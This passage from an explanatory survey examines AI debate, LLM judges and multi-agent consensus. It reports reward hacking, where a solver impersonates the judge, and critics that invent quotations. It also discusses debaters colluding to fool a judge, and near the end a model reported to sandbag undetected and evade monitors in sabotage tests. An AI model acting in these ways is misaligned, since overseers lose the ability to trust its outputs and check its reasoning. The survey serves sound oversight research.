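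Training should therefore favour provers that answer correctly, assuming it reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. A stable argument also needs fewer debates, on the order of ρ^d, before the training signal becomes clear. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is about 1,000 debates, compared with 100,000 if an opponent challenged one of ten subclaims at random in each of five rounds.

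The computation the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims. Since 2^(3q) exceeds a billion for ten subclaims, q has to be small. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which would generally take exponential computing power to find. It therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it. Correct arguments that depend on many precise steps, as mathematical proofs often do, may still lose. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had originally defined stability with conditional probabilities.

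In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of this protocol using language models and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### What judges gain from hearing both sides

Most experiments have used simpler forms of debate and compared them with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. In 2023 and 2024, debate did best when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read. Results were weaker when judges could see all the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*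 (2024) trained the debaters, also with positive results.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges who could see everything. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. Neither had to defend an assigned answer. The last column of the table shows the percentage-point improvement over consultancy in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

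| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

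In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges summarised its disagreement instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique.

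*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, some after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

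AI judges started out much more accurate than the human judges, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. Without assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The gap between debater and judge was smaller with AI judges than with human judges, so the comparison does not show that people are better judges of debate in general.

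### What happens when systems train to win

In these experiments, the debating systems had not trained against the judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same during training and had no access to the correct answers. In the baseline, the model only wrote solutions, and the judge rewarded those it rated correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 minus the reward for the solution.

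Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and eventually almost all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the baseline (72.6%) and a model trained on the correct answers (77.3%). More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, since nobody can tell when to stop training if the correct answers are unavailable.

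Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Adding a rebuttal by the solver now raised accuracy, nearly to the level debate had reached with the normal judge. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode this instruction and accuracy rose to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a goal acquired in earlier training.

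*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating several responses and selecting the best. It finds that more rounds reduce judge hacking where it occurs, but that improving only the proposer works about as well as improving both sides. The advantage of an adaptive opponent, which is central to the original idea of debate, is therefore still in doubt.

### Whether judges reward persuasion

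A judge who cannot see what the debaters know may reward whoever sounds more convincing. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit its visible text to 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis.

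*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a critic that first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising, perhaps because correct solutions still gave it the best chance of winning. The results come from a single random seed, so they are only an illustration.

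Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post about the Gemini experiment, answer that the critic doesn't have to be honest. Developers keep only the solver's first answer, and the critic is like a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, persuasive nonsense is harmless if correct answers are still rewarded more than wrong ones. This is plausible for competition mathematics, where a judge can often check a disputed step, but less reassuring for questions about values or open-ended research, where there may be nothing comparable to check. Kenton and colleagues leave these areas for future work.

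A critic that can identify correct solutions may still be unable to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have responded too little to the critic's arguments, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy.

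Using several judges might make persuasion harder, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. In Carro and colleagues' study, voting weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved on their initial accuracy. When similar AI judges deliberated, those in the minority switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. More varied groups showed the opposite pattern, so a jury of near-identical models may offer little protection against such tricks.

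The judge also cannot tell from a transcript whether the debaters are trying to defeat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters are trying to win, and that already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training while the systems are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and using full debates to catch bad behaviour only after that training.

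## Agreement among groups of language models

Language models can also debate without a judge. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and try to agree on one answer. These exchanges are more like Ann and Bob's conversations than a contest is, because the models share a task and none gains by defeating another.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of debate among copies of one language model. The copies first answer separately. Each then receives the others' full responses, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer. This step can repeat for several rounds. The copies almost always ended up with the same answer, and later versions take a vote if they don't.

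Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds got 82% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a vote without debate. On school maths problems the figures were 85%, 77% and 81%. In a problem about a chest of gems, one copy answered 225 and another 595. After reading the other copy's working, the first corrected its number of rubies, but made a new mistake about the emeralds and answered 560. A round later it gave the correct answer, 595. Sometimes the group found the right answer even though every copy had started with a wrong one.

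Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies were "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train them. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Which of the theorem's conditions hold

Copies of a model that read the same question have no private evidence, and their identical parameters give them something like a common prior. If they were Bayesians, they would agree without communicating.

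Copies of a model can disagree even when given the same prompt, because a model's output depends partly on chance. When Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put each of 198 hard science questions to GPT-4o three times with identical prompts, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. This can't happen in Aumann's model, where an agent's evidence fixes her posterior. Adding the chance events to the model's states would allow for the difference, but those events carry no information about the question. One copy can still offer another a calculation that the other did not happen to make, whereas perfect reasoners would both have made it already. So the copies' main problem is that they don't know one another's reasoning, rather than one another's evidence.

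The confidence a model states need not be its posterior either. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked three small models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. The models were extremely overconfident throughout, and debate made their stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

Copies also share their mistakes. If a question has two possible answers and each copy independently gives the right one with probability 0.6, a vote of five copies is right about 68% of the time, and a larger vote does better. But if each copy is right with probability 0.4, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and a larger vote does worse. Voting finds the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is true. Chang and Chang (2026) make a similar point in *TRACE*, that when a model checks its own work, its attempts all come from closely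 related distributions, so their agreement may be better evidence about the model than about the world.

### Debate compared with voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether debate adds anything to a vote. They gave questions from seven benchmarks to five copies of a model, and tried several kinds of debate with two, three or five rounds.

| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
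|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

They explain this with a model in which each copy in effect has a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball, and when it reads an answer, it adds a ball of that colour. The strength of its belief in an answer is the share of balls of that colour.

Suppose a copy's bag has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads the answer of another copy with the same mixture. With probability 0.6 that answer is right and the belief rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's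 belief in the right answer is a martingale if the copies it hears from, itself included, have an average belief equal to its own.

A Bayesian does better, because if a claim is true, her expected credence in it never falls. Before she sees any evidence, she too expects no change in her credence on average, but that average also covers the cases where the claim is false. Let π be her prior for a claim H, and r her posterior after evidence e.

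1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of e if H is true is r × P(e) / π.
2. Averaging r with these probabilities gives E[r given H] = E[r²] / π.
3. The average of r over all possible evidence is π, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. So E[r given H] is at least π² / π = π.

Suppose an agent assigns a claim a probability of 0.5, then sees the result of a test that is right 70% of the time. If the claim is true, the agent's probability has a 70% chance of rising to 0.7 and a 30% chance of falling to 0.3 because the result was misleading. The average is 0.58.

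The copies in the bag model don't get this improvement because they use another copy's answer only to learn how often the group gives that answer. A Bayesian would ask how much more likely a copy is to give the answer if it is true than if it is false. Her advantage depends on estimating this correctly, because the average in step 2 uses her own probabilities. If she treats five copies' shared mistake as five independent reports, her credence in the truth can fall on average.

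Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as expected for a martingale. The arithmetic results for Qwen fit less well. A single copy got 81% of these problems right, but after three rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others, the group's vote was right only 67% of the time. The vote can be wrong only if at most two of the five copies are right, so the copies' average accuracy after the debate was at most about 80%, and lower unless two copies were right every time the vote was wrong. Debate therefore probably made the copies less accurate on these problems.

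The martingale result also depends on its symmetry condition. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two are compatible because debate helps when right answers have more influence than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. Letting the copies keep or adopt the majority's answer, which requires no answer key, raised accuracy after two rounds from 73% to 76%, still just below a majority vote without debate.

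### Groups that abandon right answers

A model may change its answer during a debate for reasons unrelated to the debate. To separate the causes, Hao and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasons.

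With no information about the other copies, the model changed 37% of its answers. Of the answers it kept, it changed 29% to another copy's answer when it could see what the others had chosen. These switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another 316 times. Reading the others' reasons did not make switching more reliable. Of the 487 switches that happened only when the copies could also read reasons, 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 made a right answer wrong.

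Reading one another's reasons did not make the group's vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. The vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions in both cases, and reconsidering alone used far less text. Du and colleagues had compared debate with reconsidering and with voting, but not with a vote taken after reconsidering, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from discussion. How often copies change their answers also depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

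Bertalanič and Fortuna added another control in which the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. Their groups had ten copies and ran for three rounds. Every column of the table except the first gives the result of a vote.

| Model | Test | One copy | Debate | Reconsidering alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
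| Ministral-3-8B | Maths | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Academic subjects | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Academic subjects | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Academic subjects | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate never beat reconsidering alone, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. On the maths problems, Ministral copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. On the academic questions, Qwen's copies conformed too readily. On average 90% of them agreed by the last round, but the group was right only 61% of the time, even though at least one copy still had the right answer on 74% of the questions.

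A Bayesian would also follow the majority if she had reason to think that the others' errors were independent, so doing so is not in itself a mistake. The evidence against it here is that accuracy was lower with the discussion than without it. Wynn and Satija (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.90 between how often agents abandon right answers and a score for sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily. This correlation is less informative than it looks because both measures count cases of giving in.

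Models can also express agreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet models ended with the same answer they started with in at least 92% of comparisons. Their statements of agreement therefore mostly reflected the instructions they were given, and should not be treated as reports of their posteriors.

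### Whether agents reach consensus at all

Language models can fail to agree even when no answer is more correct than another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the assigned numbers within 50 rounds. Every agent received every message, and none had a reason to prefer a particular number. The agents agreed in only 41.6% of 600 runs, and most of the failed runs ran out of time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 16%. Larger groups agreed less often than smaller ones.

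The agents could have agreed after a single exchange if they had all followed a rule such as "everyone take the lowest number", but they had no rule in common. Doubt about the others' motives also made agreement less likely. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75% of runs when its prompt did not mention saboteurs and in 59% when the prompt warned that there might be some, although there were none.

Computer scientists have long had algorithms for reaching agreement when some members of a group are faulty or hostile. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that language models often fail to reach agreement where such algorithms guarantee it. Passing the models' proposals through a classical filter restores consensus when all the agents can communicate with one another. The filter supplies the common rule that the agents lacked, but it doesn't ensure that the answer they agree on is true.

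Hostile members of a group can misreport their confidence, so in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) the agent that receives an answer calculates how much to trust it. Agreement may also be a temporary coincidence. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents can agree in one round and disagree in the next, so a system needs to test whether an agreement is stable before acting on it.

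### Using disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, argue that for questions about values, a system should use disagreement to decide what to do next instead of trying to eliminate it. They had five agents, all the same model but with prompts that stressed different concerns such as harm or free expression, judge whether to keep or remove 600 online posts. They compared the agents' verdicts and written reasons, and checked how much human readers had disagreed about each post, on a scale from 0 to 1.

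| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Proposed response | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Accept the verdict and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Same | Accept the verdict | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | Ask a person to decide | 76 | 0.78 |

Agents that give similar reasons but reach different verdicts seem to understand the post in the same way but weigh the values differently, and more discussion may not change that. Agreement on a verdict is more reassuring when the agents' reasons differ, much as Carol learned more from two separate tests than from two reports of one test.

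The results support only part of this scheme. Human disagreement was clearly lower when the agents agreed on a verdict, but it hardly differed between the two groups of posts on which they disagreed, which gives little support for treating those groups differently. The rule for similar reasons and the same verdict looks risky, since the system would automatically accept verdicts on posts about which people disagreed a good deal. Wawer and Chudziak call the check preliminary. They also measured the similarity of the texts, which may not match the similarity of whatever produced the verdicts.

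### Whether written reasons produced the answer

If a model's written reasoning really produced its answer, other agents could look for a faulty step in it. They could also notice when two copies had made the same mistake, and count their answers as one. Researchers test whether the reasoning produced the answer, a property called faithfulness, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors and checking whether the answer changes. Chang and Chang's review notes that answers can survive these changes, which suggests that the reasoning is often an after-the-fact explanation. Models trained to reason step by step also usually don't mention a hint they have used.

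An agreement procedure could use these tests to give less weight to reasons that make no difference to the answer. But faithful reasoning can still be wrong, and a model that passes the tests may behave differently in a debate.

### What models can report about themselves

The bounds on disagreement require each agent to be certain of its own probabilities. Tests of introspection examine how well a model knows its own state, and a model that could report its own tendencies accurately would come closer to meeting this requirement. Qian cites earlier work which found that models have only limited access to their own tendencies.

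Better introspection might not be enough to make exchanging probabilities useful. In their maze experiments, Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models stated with the frequencies of their answers over ten attempts. Exchanging the frequencies helped GPT-4.1-mini but made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, whose frequencies were mostly very overconfident. With perfect introspection, GPT-5.4-nano could have reported how strongly it favoured each move, but its partner would still have needed a record of outcomes to learn how often such moves were right.

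### Exchanging numbers instead of words

Models could also send each other internally computed numbers instead of language. Shi and colleagues tried a limited form of this with small neural networks that each saw half the cells of a maze. The networks solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged their full output probabilities for the next move, but stopped improving when they exchanged only their preferred moves.

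A small example explains the difference. Ann knows the random signs b₁ and b₃, Bob knows b₂, each sign is +1 or −1, and an event has probability

1/2 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

If the agents say only whether the event is more likely than not, b₁ determines every announcement and the other two signs are never revealed. Their final answer is then wrong whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. If they announce probabilities, each announcement reveals one more sign, and after three announcements they have the right answer.

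The networks could use each other's numbers because Shi and colleagues had trained them to do so. This training took the place of the commonly known information structure in Aumann's model. Models without such training might be unable to use each other's internal values, even if those values contained all the relevant information.

Sending more information can do harm. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano exchanged their full written responses, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solves over 85% when it sees the whole maze. Corrected probabilities worked better, partly because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a rule that replaced "up" and "left" with even odds on "down" and "right" worked about as well as the correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than this rule, so it also used information in the model's own probabilities.

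### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Methods that rely on written reasoning may become less useful as models change. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

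These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do but not how it would behave in an ordinary group discussion. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it rates Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. But a procedure that relies on agreement because the agents' reasons look independent would be vulnerable to a model that can control which reasons it shows.

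Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts are also worried about Astra's looped architecture, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its calculation without writing anything down. They worry less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. There would then be no written reasoning to check with faithfulness tests, but conversation calibration would still work.
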